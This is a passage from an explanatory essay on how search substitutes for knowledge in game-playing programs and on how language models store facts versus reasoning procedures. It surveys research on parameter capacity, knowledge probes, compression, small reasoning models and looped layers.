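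Braun also distilled the search results from 20 million positions into a student with about 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer. The student reached 2,697 with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000. It therefore needed about 100 times as many searches to play roughly as well as the full network did with 1,000, which gives two measured points near the same trade-off curve between network size and search. The small network saves memory but not much time, since an earlier student of almost the same size could run only about three times as many searches as its teacher in the same period.

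When Braun compared another student with its teacher, the teacher led by 176 points when each ran 25 searches and by 258 points when each ran 250. The student's guesses were less accurate, so more of its search went into poor lines and extra searches helped the teacher more.

Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, compared the effects of search, training data and network size on a chess program. The program used a network of 3.45 million parameters trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Running 12,800 simulations per move raised its rating by 519 points. Eight times more training data added about 90 points, and up to twice as many parameters made no measurable difference. Alsakka concludes that search was by far the most effective resource in this setting. The rating gains support this conclusion, but the extra search also raised the time per move from about two milliseconds to 14 seconds,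 a 7,000-fold increase. The user has to wait that long on every move, while the developer has to train on the extra data only once.

### Does copying a search engine count as playing without search?

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a network trained to play strong chess without looking ahead. The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. It predicts the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. The program reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs.

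The network learned from 10 million games that Stockfish had analysed. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion combinations of a position and a move, or roughly 24 years of computation in total. Critics objected that a network copying the output of so much search can hardly show that chess doesn't need search. Ruoss and colleagues argued that a network can compress a search engine's judgements well enough to apply them to new positions, which make up most of a chess game after the opening. They never claimed that search had played no part in training.

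The network plays very well without building a search tree, but its skill came almost entirely from a huge amount of earlier search, compiled into the network. Both sides can therefore be right, because they are answering different questions about how the network performs and where its skill originated.

The network may still do something like search internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could often use the network's internal activity to predict the move it would make two turns later. Interfering with this information made the network play worse. Some of what looks like recognition may therefore be a short, fixed amount of lookahead that the network learned to do in a single pass.

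The DeepMind network also had trouble finishing games. When several moves were almost certain to win, it could switch between plans without making progress. For games on Lichess, its builders let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. A network can predict that a position is winning without having a plan to win it, while a program that searches can at least check which moves bring checkmate closer.

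### Stratego and hidden information

Search is harder when a player can't see the whole position. In Stratego, each player can secretly arrange 40 pieces in more than 10^33 ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000.

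Ataraxos uses one network to choose moves and another to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it generates a set of likely arrangements and plays out each promising move for up to 40 turns, with the first network playing both sides. It then shifts its choice towards the moves that did best. This search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, equivalent to scoring about 67 per cent against the network alone. The gain is small compared with the 1,593 points in Braun's chess study. But chance narrows the gaps between Stratego players, and this kind of search improves the network's choice only once, so more computation can't raise the rating indefinitely.

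Search even made the Stratego program worse when Sokota and colleagues removed a rule that kept its choices close to the network's original preferences. The rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the network without search. The playouts assumed that the opponent would play like the network, so the unrestricted search found moves that exploited the network's quirks and failed against other opponents. Search can be no better than the model it uses, and in Stratego that model includes a guess about how the opponent thinks.

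### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton drew partly on this history to argue against building human knowledge into programs. He wrote that such knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to add, but that progress eventually stalls. He attributed the breakthroughs to search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

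AlphaZero fits Sutton's argument well, because he objects only to knowledge that people put in by hand. The program had none of the features experts wrote for Stockfish, yet it discovered the most popular human openings by itself and stored far more about chess than anyone could write down.

Deep Blue is a mixed case because it combined massive search with hand-written chess knowledge that its builders spent years developing. Sutton treats its victory over Kasparov as a success for search, and it was one compared with programs that imitated human thinking. But no one tested how Deep Blue would have done against Kasparov without the hand-written knowledge.

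The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still build a lot of knowledge into learning systems when they design them. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same pattern detectors across an image or a board because their designers knew that a useful pattern can appear in many places. Alsakka's results support Brooks. A convolutional network with 3.45 million parameters played as well as a plain network with 14.4 million, and needed 22 times less data. Sutton's argument is still a good reason to avoid writing a subject's content into a program, but some human knowledge of the subject's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed.

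### Where games mislead

Games are unusually favourable to search. A program has the exact rules, can try moves without consequences, and can determine for certain who won. Braun's 100 billion simulations were feasible because each took a tiny fraction of a second. The same number of one-minute laboratory experiments, run one after another, would take about 190,000 years. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work for decisions where people can build fast, accurate simulators, which is possible for some engineering problems but much harder for a new drug or a negotiation.

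Games also need hardly any factual knowledge. Everything a chess player could want to know about a position follows from the rules, so a program with enough computation could work it out. Computation alone cannot derive the date of Napoleon's death, or the mass spectrum of an unmeasured compound whose physics nobody can simulate accurately. AlphaZero is strong evidence that search can replace what experts have learned about a closed system of rules, but almost no evidence that it can replace facts about the world.

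## How many facts a language model can hold

A language model either holds a fact, such as the date of Napoleon's death, in its parameters or has to get it from an outside source. Researchers have estimated how many such facts a given number of parameters can hold and examined whether newer models of the same size hold more.

### How a fact gets into the parameters

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented passages to the training text of OLMo, an open language model, to track how it learned new facts. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars, which could not have appeared in earlier training text. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each appearance, the model gave a higher probability to the right words in sentences about the passage, but part of the gain faded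 as it trained on other text. Common facts come up again before the last gain has gone, but rare ones may not, which would explain why models are bad at them.

OLMo's 7-billion-parameter version gained more from each appearance of a fact than its 1-billion-parameter version. Later checkpoints, which had trained on more text, did not gain more than earlier ones. Longer pretraining therefore seems to add facts mainly because it exposes the model to more of them, more often, rather than because the model gets better at learning them.

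In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models on biographies of imaginary people. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common, then stopped improving for a while before they began to learn about individuals. During this plateau they were learning to connect a person's name with the details that followed. When the researchers gave a new model the connections that an earlier model had learned by the end of its plateau, the new model skipped the plateau. Training a finished model on new people quickly damaged its recall of the old ones, so it is hard to add facts to a model afterwards.

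### How the model recalls it

Most language models pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found three steps:

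1. Early feed-forward layers add information about Beats Music at the last word of its name.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the end of the sentence.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to pick out "Apple" from the information about Beats Music.

When Geva and colleagues blocked information from passing from the name to the end of the sentence in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. The third step occurred in about 70 per cent of the predictions they studied. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some attention units that extract facts about the subject whatever the question, and others that favour every answer of the right type. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the first kind might support "Chicago" and "basketball" and the second kind "basketball" and "tennis", so only "basketball" gets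 support from both.

In some models, a single neuron can give access to many facts about one person or place. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons for 200 well-known names in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. For 131 of them, reversing the neuron's effect stopped the model from recalling facts about that name while leaving other facts nearly intact. They also replaced names with "X" in questions the model could already answer, and switched on the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was among the model's top five answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they switched on another name's neuron. The effect was weaker in the six other models they tested.

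Such a neuron probably works more like an index entry than a container for the facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that recalling one fact usually takes several layers, and that for most of the facts studied, at least one other set of layers could do the same. Researchers can't yet count a model's facts by looking inside it, so they estimate the number from its answers.

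### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) could count the facts a network had learned because they had invented all of them. A program generated up to 20 million imaginary people with randomly chosen details. It produced their biographies from sentence templates, so the same facts appeared in many different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks from scratch only on these biographies.

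A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. The details of each person add up as follows:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
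| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also named the city where each person worked, but the employer determined the city, so it added no information. Names added a few more bits.

The method gives credit for partial knowledge. A model that assigns equal probability to all 200 birth cities gets no bits for that detail, while one that assigns the right city a probability of one half gets 6.64 bits, one fewer than if it were certain.

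Networks with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Their depth and width made little difference. Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times during training to reach this level, and with 100 appearances networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With a marker similar to a website's name at the start of each useful passage, they stored half as much.

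To save memory, developers often round a trained model's parameters, which is called quantization. Rounding them from 16 bits to 8 lost almost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Eight gigabytes of memory can fit 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each, which would hold up to 16 billion bits of knowledge. It can also fit 16 billion parameters at 4 bits each, but they would hold only about 11 billion bits. Better rounding methods could change that comparison.

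At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model could hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, enough for the details, excluding names, of about 126 million of the imaginary people. A 1-trillion-parameter model could hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes, enough for 42 billion people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the total were close to 14 billion, the smaller model could hold about 43 per cent of it, and the larger could hold it more than 140 times over.

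Real models will hold fewer facts than this because they also need parameters for grammar and skills, and because most rare facts appear in their training data far fewer than 1,000 times. The trillion-parameter figure also assumes that the same rate holds for a model 2,000 times larger than any in the experiment.

### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested real models with 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a small museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six models of increasing size. For example, a question went into the third tier if the third-smallest model could answer it but the second-smallest could not. The seventh tier held questions that none of the six could answer.

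The first version, from April 2026, tested 89 open models, whose sizes are public. Scores rose by about 14.7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters.

Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found two serious problems. First, each wrong answer subtracted a point, but Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero, which the paper said it did not do. A small model that guessed at 200 hard questions and got 10 right and 190 wrong should score −90 per cent, but the code would give it zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly most often, and it made scores appear to rise too slowly with size. A closed model with a high score therefore looked far larger than it should have. Second, 131 questions, or about 9 per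 cent, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Many were about a researcher who shared a name with another.

Correcting both problems lowered the size estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Li then revised the paper, dropping the penalty for wrong answers and removing 89 faulty questions. The new estimate was 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In the revised version, scores rise by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, so a five-point error in a model's score doubles or halves its size estimate. The estimate will also be too low if a model refuses to answer questions it could have got right.

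The link between size and recall held up in the revised version, where size explains 91 per cent of the variation in scores among 93 open models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found independent support for the link by asking 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checking whether the references existed. Among 16 models of known size, the number of parameters and the amount published on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

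Li also compared two ways of measuring the size of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in recall, compared with 41 per cent for the parameters active at one time. The outside researchers pointed out that the gap is partly a statistical effect, because most of these models have similar numbers of active parameters. But Allen-Zhu and Li found the same thing in their controlled experiment. An ordinary network stored only about 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts network of the same total size that used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, which suggests that parameters store facts even when the model isn't using them.

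Even a large model can fail to learn a fact that its training text rarely mentions. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's questions, models got the name right 73 per cent of the time and the founding or opening year 47 per cent of the time. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. This gap is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that a model learns each fact through repeated appearances of that fact.

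### Skills improved at a fixed size, but recall did not

The most important result to survive was that newer models did not hold more rare facts than older models of the same size. The first version covered open models released between 2023 and April 2026. The outside researchers confirmed the result in several ways, including by comparing models from the same company. The revision extended the period to June 2026. At a fixed size, scores changed by 0.13 percentage points a month (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

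Scores on tests of skill rose much faster. Li collected developers' published results and estimated the monthly change for models of the same size:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Change per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about difficult science questions | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | +0.82 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | +0.58 |
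| SimpleQA | Recall of short facts | +0.03 |

Among models of the same size, scores rose about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and barely rose on SimpleQA. These figures come from small samples, 30 models for GPQA Diamond and ten for SimpleQA. Developers may also train on questions similar to those in well-known tests, so some of the gain may not carry over to other problems.

Neither version of the study found a significant change over time, even though they scored refusals differently. This makes it less likely that newer models know more than older ones but score no better because they refuse to answer more often. The first version penalised wrong answers, so a model could raise its score by refusing questions it would have got wrong. The revised version gave no such reward.

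The difference makes sense because one rule can cover many cases, while each unrelated fact has to be stored separately. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, but a model that has learned long multiplication doesn't need to store their products. Better training could also replace a clumsy method with a shorter one that works more often. But no rule produces 81 million random birth dates, so a model would have to store each one however well it was trained.

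This is among the clearest signs that factual knowledge and reasoning scale differently, since it compares the two over the same period at a fixed model size. It doesn't prove that models have run out of room for facts, because developers may have had little reason to teach them the opening dates of obscure museums. A model trained specifically on such facts might do better, but Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that it would eventually reach a limit set by its size.

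### What compression damages

If facts need more room than reasoning, making a model smaller should damage recall before reasoning. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and smaller models distilled from it. The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition, and MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require linking several facts in sequence. The models had to answer from memory.

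| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 73.3 | 17.0 |
| Distilled Llama | 70 billion | 65.6 | 13.3 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 64.4 | 2.7 |
| Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 42.2 | 0.0 |

The 32-billion-parameter model kept 88 per cent of R1's score in mathematics but only 16 per cent of its score on MuSiQue. Qwen and Llama were trained on different text, so it is fairer to compare the two Llama models with each other. The smaller one scored about two-thirds as high as the larger one in mathematics and got no MuSiQue questions exactly right. MuSiQue probably exaggerates the loss of individual facts, because one missing fact is enough to make an answer wrong.

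Pruning, which removes parameters from a trained model, gives less consistent results. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports that pruning damaged recall of facts from training much sooner than the ability to use facts supplied in the prompt. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), earlier tests found that some kinds of pruning removed over 97 per cent of a model's accuracy on a factual quiz. But when Zhang and colleagues pruned half the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model, its AIME score fell by almost two-thirds, to 23.3, while its MuSiQue score fell by half. *UniComp* (2026) also found greater damage to reasoning. One pruned model kept 84 per cent of its performance on knowledge tests but only 40 per cent on reasoning tests. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise the right answer.

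Longer solutions have more steps at which a mistake can ruin them, which may explain much of this. Suppose pruning raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1 to 1 per cent per step. The model would still recall a fact correctly 99 per cent of the time if recall took one step, but its chance of completing a 100-step solution would fall from 90 to 37 per cent. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning lowered a reasoning model's score by 14 points on AIME but by only 1.9 on a test of school mathematics, where solutions are much shorter.

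The damage from pruning also depends on which parameters are removed. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) found that standard methods try to preserve how a model processes its prompt but neglect the reasoning it writes afterwards. Taking that reasoning into account reduced the damage considerably. Pruning therefore shows how well a model works after losing parameters it had learned to rely on. Distillation is better evidence of how many parameters each ability needs, because the smaller model can learn to make the best use of those it has.

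### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store a fact if it can search for it or find it in the prompt. Even small models, or models with many parameters removed, can do this fairly well. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, removing up to 70 per cent of a model's parameters lowered its accuracy by no more than 5 per cent on questions whose answers were in an accompanying passage. The passages contradicted what the model had learned in training, so it couldn't have answered from memory. Looking things up helps most with rare facts, and it avoids the damage that Zucchet and colleagues saw when they trained new facts into a finished model.

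A long prompt can hold only a tiny fraction of the facts that a model's parameters can. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies takes up about 75 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. A prompt of a million tokens would hold about 13,000 biographies, and someone or something would have to choose the right ones. A 3-billion-parameter model could store the details of 126 million people.

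Choosing what to look up is easy when the question contains the search terms, as in "When did this museum open?" It is harder when the solver doesn't know what kind of fact would help. Someone stuck on the T-shaped tiles could look up colouring arguments, but only if she suspected that colour was relevant. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can search for the patient's symptoms, but they may match hundreds of more common diseases. If she remembers that the disease exists, she can look up the rest. A name and a rough description take far less room to store than everything about the disease, so a fairly small index in a model's parameters could make a large library useful.

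A model also has to recognise when it needs to look something up. If it is sure of a wrong date, it has no reason to check, however good its search tool is. When GPT-4.1 didn't get Li's most obscure questions right, it gave a wrong answer 98 or 99 per cent of the time instead of saying it didn't know. The average for Anthropic's Claude models was 11 per cent. Zucchet and colleagues found that their small models became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began to learn about individuals.

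## How small a strong reasoner can be

A model that can look facts up might not need most of its parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls what would be left a "cognitive core". In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wanted models to have less memory and keep only "the algorithms for thought" and things like the idea of an experiment. Such a core would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. Karpathy guessed that a very good one could fit in a billion parameters, at a time when the best models had about a trillion. Patel was surprised the guess wasn't lower, given how fast small models were improving.

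Karpathy claimed that good reasoning takes few parameters and that memory gets in the way of reasoning. He thinks people have to find general patterns because they memorise badly, while models are distracted by the documents they have memorised. A small model that reasons well would be evidence for the first claim, but showing that memory gets in the way would require removing it and seeing reasoning improve.

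### Training a three-billion-parameter reasoner

The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released a small reasoning model in June 2026. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe how they built it from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an Alibaba model with three billion parameters that had already learned from a large amount of computer code. They trained it in this order:

1. Stronger "teacher" models wrote several solutions to each problem in mathematics, code and science. Xu and colleagues filtered out the faulty ones and trained the small model to imitate the rest, along with examples of ordinary conversation.
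2. They repeated this with harder problems. They kept only those with solutions of at least 5,000 tokens that their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed at least six times out of eight.
3. The model practised mathematics, then code, then science through reinforcement learning. Problems that it solved about half the time counted most. A late phase of the mathematics practice gave shorter correct solutions a higher reward.
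4. Xu and colleagues collected correct solutions from the versions of the model that had finished each subject, and trained a single model on them.
5. A last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow instructions, such as a required format or number of items.

During the first two stages, Xu and colleagues looked for versions of the model that found many different correct solutions, even if others did better on a single try. They then merged the best versions for each subject. Reinforcement learning can reward a good approach only if the model sometimes tries it, so early variety gives it more good approaches to reward later.

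### Where it kept up and where it fell behind

Xu and colleagues compared VibeThinker-3B with leading models of late 2025 and early 2026, mostly using scores that the other developers had published:

| Test | VibeThinker-3B (3 billion parameters) | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size not public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
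| HMMT25 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 76.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (competition programming) | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

On AIME26, the model matched DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which are about 220 and 330 times larger. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the model's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less than one question. IMO-AnswerBench allows a more reliable comparison because it has 400 problems. On that benchmark, the small model came within two points of DeepSeek V3.2 and seven of Gemini 3 Pro.

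VibeThinker-3B also did well on new programming problems. In eight LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, it passed 123 of 128 first attempts, one more than GPT-5.2 and one fewer than Gemini 3 Flash. The contests had only 32 problems, with four attempts at each. Four of the model's five failures came in a single contest where several much larger models also failed four times, so one hard problem probably caused all four. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, the contests took place after training ended, which would mean the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

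Extra thinking time helped more in mathematics than in science. Xu and colleagues had the model make 32 attempts at each problem, pick out five claims that each attempt depended on, and try to refute them. It then chose the answer with the most support from attempts whose claims had survived. An attempt with four of its five claims intact counted about a third as much (0.8⁵) as one with all five. This removed about half of the model's errors on AIME26 but less than a tenth on GPQA-Diamond. Missing facts would explain the difference, since a model can't recover them by checking its work. But the method removed only 18 per cent of errors on IMO-AnswerBench, so some of the model's mistakes are hard to fix this way even when it needs few facts.

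### The Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, that abilities differ in how they use parameters as well as in how many they need. In their account, verifiable reasoning, where answers can be checked reliably, is "compressible into compact reasoning cores" because it consists mainly of search, satisfying constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, which a model can reuse on many problems. General knowledge and all-round competence need "broad parameter coverage" because a model has to store many facts and concepts and handle many rare situations. They don't claim that a small reasoning model can replace a large general one.

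The test results support only part of this hypothesis. VibeThinker-3B trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 21.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, which fits the hypothesis. But it trailed by almost as much, 20.2 points, on OJBench, where a program checks every answer. Either the hardest programming problems need more parameters than the hypothesis suggests, or three billion parameters are enough and the training was inadequate.

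GPQA-Diamond is also a poor test of stored facts. Li found that newer models score much higher on it than older ones of the same size without recalling more rare facts, so much of the score must depend on something else. Qwen3.5-4B, only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, outscored the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano, 76.2 to 73.0. A quiz on obscure facts would have tested the hypothesis more directly, but Xu and colleagues didn't report one. The best evidence that broad knowledge needs many parameters still comes from experiments on recall.

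### A compact core can still be a library

A language model with three billion parameters is small, but it has room for a large number of techniques. At two bits per parameter, it could hold up to 6 billion bits. If describing a technique and when to use it takes a page of text, and that page compresses to about 3,000 bits, a hundred thousand techniques would take up 300 million bits, or 5 per cent of the model's capacity. Being able to use a technique surely takes more room than describing it, but the collection would fit even at ten times the size. A hundred thousand is also twice the usual estimate of the number of chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces, that a chess master knows.

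VibeThinker-3B had many chances to build up such a collection. Its base model had learned from other people's code, and its teachers' solutions showed it which techniques to try, when to check a step and when to start again. Much of what it holds is therefore the stored results of search, and larger models did a good deal of that searching. Its results show that a small model can hold strong reasoning, but not that anyone could have produced that reasoning without building larger models first.

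Contest problems also suit a solver who knows many techniques. Problem setters want contestants to finish within a few hours, using methods they could have studied, so a new problem is usually a new combination of familiar ideas. The LeetCode contests are good evidence that the model wasn't remembering answers, but it could still have been remembering methods. Similarly, someone who knows the colouring argument for dominoes can solve the puzzle about T-shaped tiles without having seen it before.

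There is some direct evidence that models reason with procedures they learned from their training text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text to estimate which documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For questions within a single type of mathematical task, the same document often had a similar influence on many answers. The most influential documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code.

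We would expect this if the models had learned methods, because a page that explains how to find the slope of a line helps with every pair of points, while a page that gives the date of Napoleon's death helps with only one question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were combining procedures from many documents rather than retrieving answers. But they studied only three simple kinds of mathematics problem, so it isn't clear that harder reasoning works the same way.

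On this evidence, a compact core is mostly procedural knowledge. This is consistent with the hypothesis of Xu and colleagues, who claim only that reasoning compresses well, because a method that solves thousands of problems is a very compressed record of their solutions. A small model can therefore still know a fair amount, as VibeThinker-3B does.

### Whether good abstractions need size

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, likes the idea of a cognitive core but doubts that it can go very far. People learn a technique from concrete examples before applying it more widely. If a model's grasp of the technique depends on those examples, removing them would remove the technique. He also cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for broader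 ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs broad abstractions and small models don't have room for them, a small core will always reason less well than a large model.

VibeThinker-3B weakens this argument for mathematics and programming, where a small set of abstractions applies to many problems. It provides little evidence about subjects such as medicine or law, where someone may need thousands of concepts to recognize what kind of problem they have. The physics students who sorted problems by whether they involved springs or slopes lacked concepts of this kind.

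Models can learn some procedures from examples that contain no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that giving models abstract, structured data before they saw ordinary language, code or mathematics improved what they learned afterwards. But the models later trained on ordinary text, so the result doesn't show how much they could have done without it.

### Cutting out what a model has memorised

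Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Goodfire tried to remove memorised text from a trained model and then checked what else it had lost. Their paper, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss responds to a small change in the parameters in a particular direction.

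Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. Each passage depends on its own private direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage, and all of them depend on one shared rule, with a curvature of 5. Averaged over the passages, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1, while the shared one still has 5. So the directions with low average curvature are the ones that few inputs use.

Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. This table shows how much of its original performance the model kept:

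| Ability | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning survived and recitation almost disappeared, as the idea of a cognitive core would predict. Unexpectedly, mathematics fell further than factual recall, mainly because of arithmetic errors. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that little else in the network uses. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell which.

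The edit barely reduced accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. The edit therefore separated widely used parts of the network from narrowly used ones. This is not quite the same as separating reasoning from knowledge, because a famous fact can depend on widely used parts and a specialised procedure on narrowly used ones.

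Some logic scores rose slightly after the edit, which weakly supports Karpathy's claim that memory hinders reasoning. But these results come from one fairly small model, and the edit also made it worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could restore some of the memorised text, a problem that also affects attempts to remove dangerous knowledge.

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) argue in *Digital Metabolism* that erasing facts can push a model towards more structured reasoning. They trained a half-billion-parameter model to forget which countries 15 cities are in, but still answer correctly when the prompt contained the answer. Its unaided recall fell from 100 per cent to zero. It then started dividing its answers to school mathematics problems into numbered steps. They suggest this happened because forgetting had freed capacity for logic.

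That explanation is very unlikely. Fifteen choices among 200 countries take about 115 bits to store, and the model could hold up to a billion. Peng and colleagues give two sample answers and no accuracy scores, and the original model had solved both problems correctly. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the training method may simply have made the model wordier. The experiment shows that a model can still use information in its prompt after a few facts are suppressed, but it provides no evidence that the model reasons better.

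### Running the same layers again

If storage depends on parameters and reasoning on the number of steps, running the same layers several times should improve only reasoning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on very small models in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*. To measure storage, they had models with 5 million and 20 million parameters memorise long lists of random numbers. Repeating the layers made almost no difference to how much the models could store.

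To measure reasoning, researchers trained models on computer-generated word problems and tested them on problems that took 15 operations to solve. A model with four layers and 50 million parameters solved 46.3 per cent of them. Running those layers three times, for a depth of 12, raised the score to 62.05 per cent, about the same as that of a model with 12 separate layers and three times as many parameters. The test had only 500 problems, but a gain of nearly 16 points is far too large to be chance. More repetition didn't always help, and one model did worse at a depth of 32 than at 16.

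Other experiments had similar results. In *CHASE* (2026), a different type of network with 24 separate layers solved 37.45 per cent of the hardest problems in an artificial arithmetic task. A version that ran four layers six times, which takes the same amount of computation, solved 99.35 per cent. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this repetition to language models called Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes through their layers, the models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most tests. In separate experiments, networks with up to 40 million parameters stored about two bits per parameter with or without repetition.

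Experiments like these are among the cleanest ways to separate knowledge from reasoning in a neural network, because researchers can change the amount of computation without changing the number of parameters. But the artificial problems supply every fact the solver needs, so the experiments can't show how well extra passes would make up for missing concepts.

Running one block of layers four times takes as much computation as running four different blocks once each, but it improves the prediction of ordinary text less. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) estimates that a block run *r* times is equivalent to *r* to the power 0.46 different blocks, so four passes are equivalent to about 1.9 blocks. Reusing layers therefore suits a developer who is short of memory, but one who is short of computation would usually do better to add parameters.

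### A lookup table for familiar phrases

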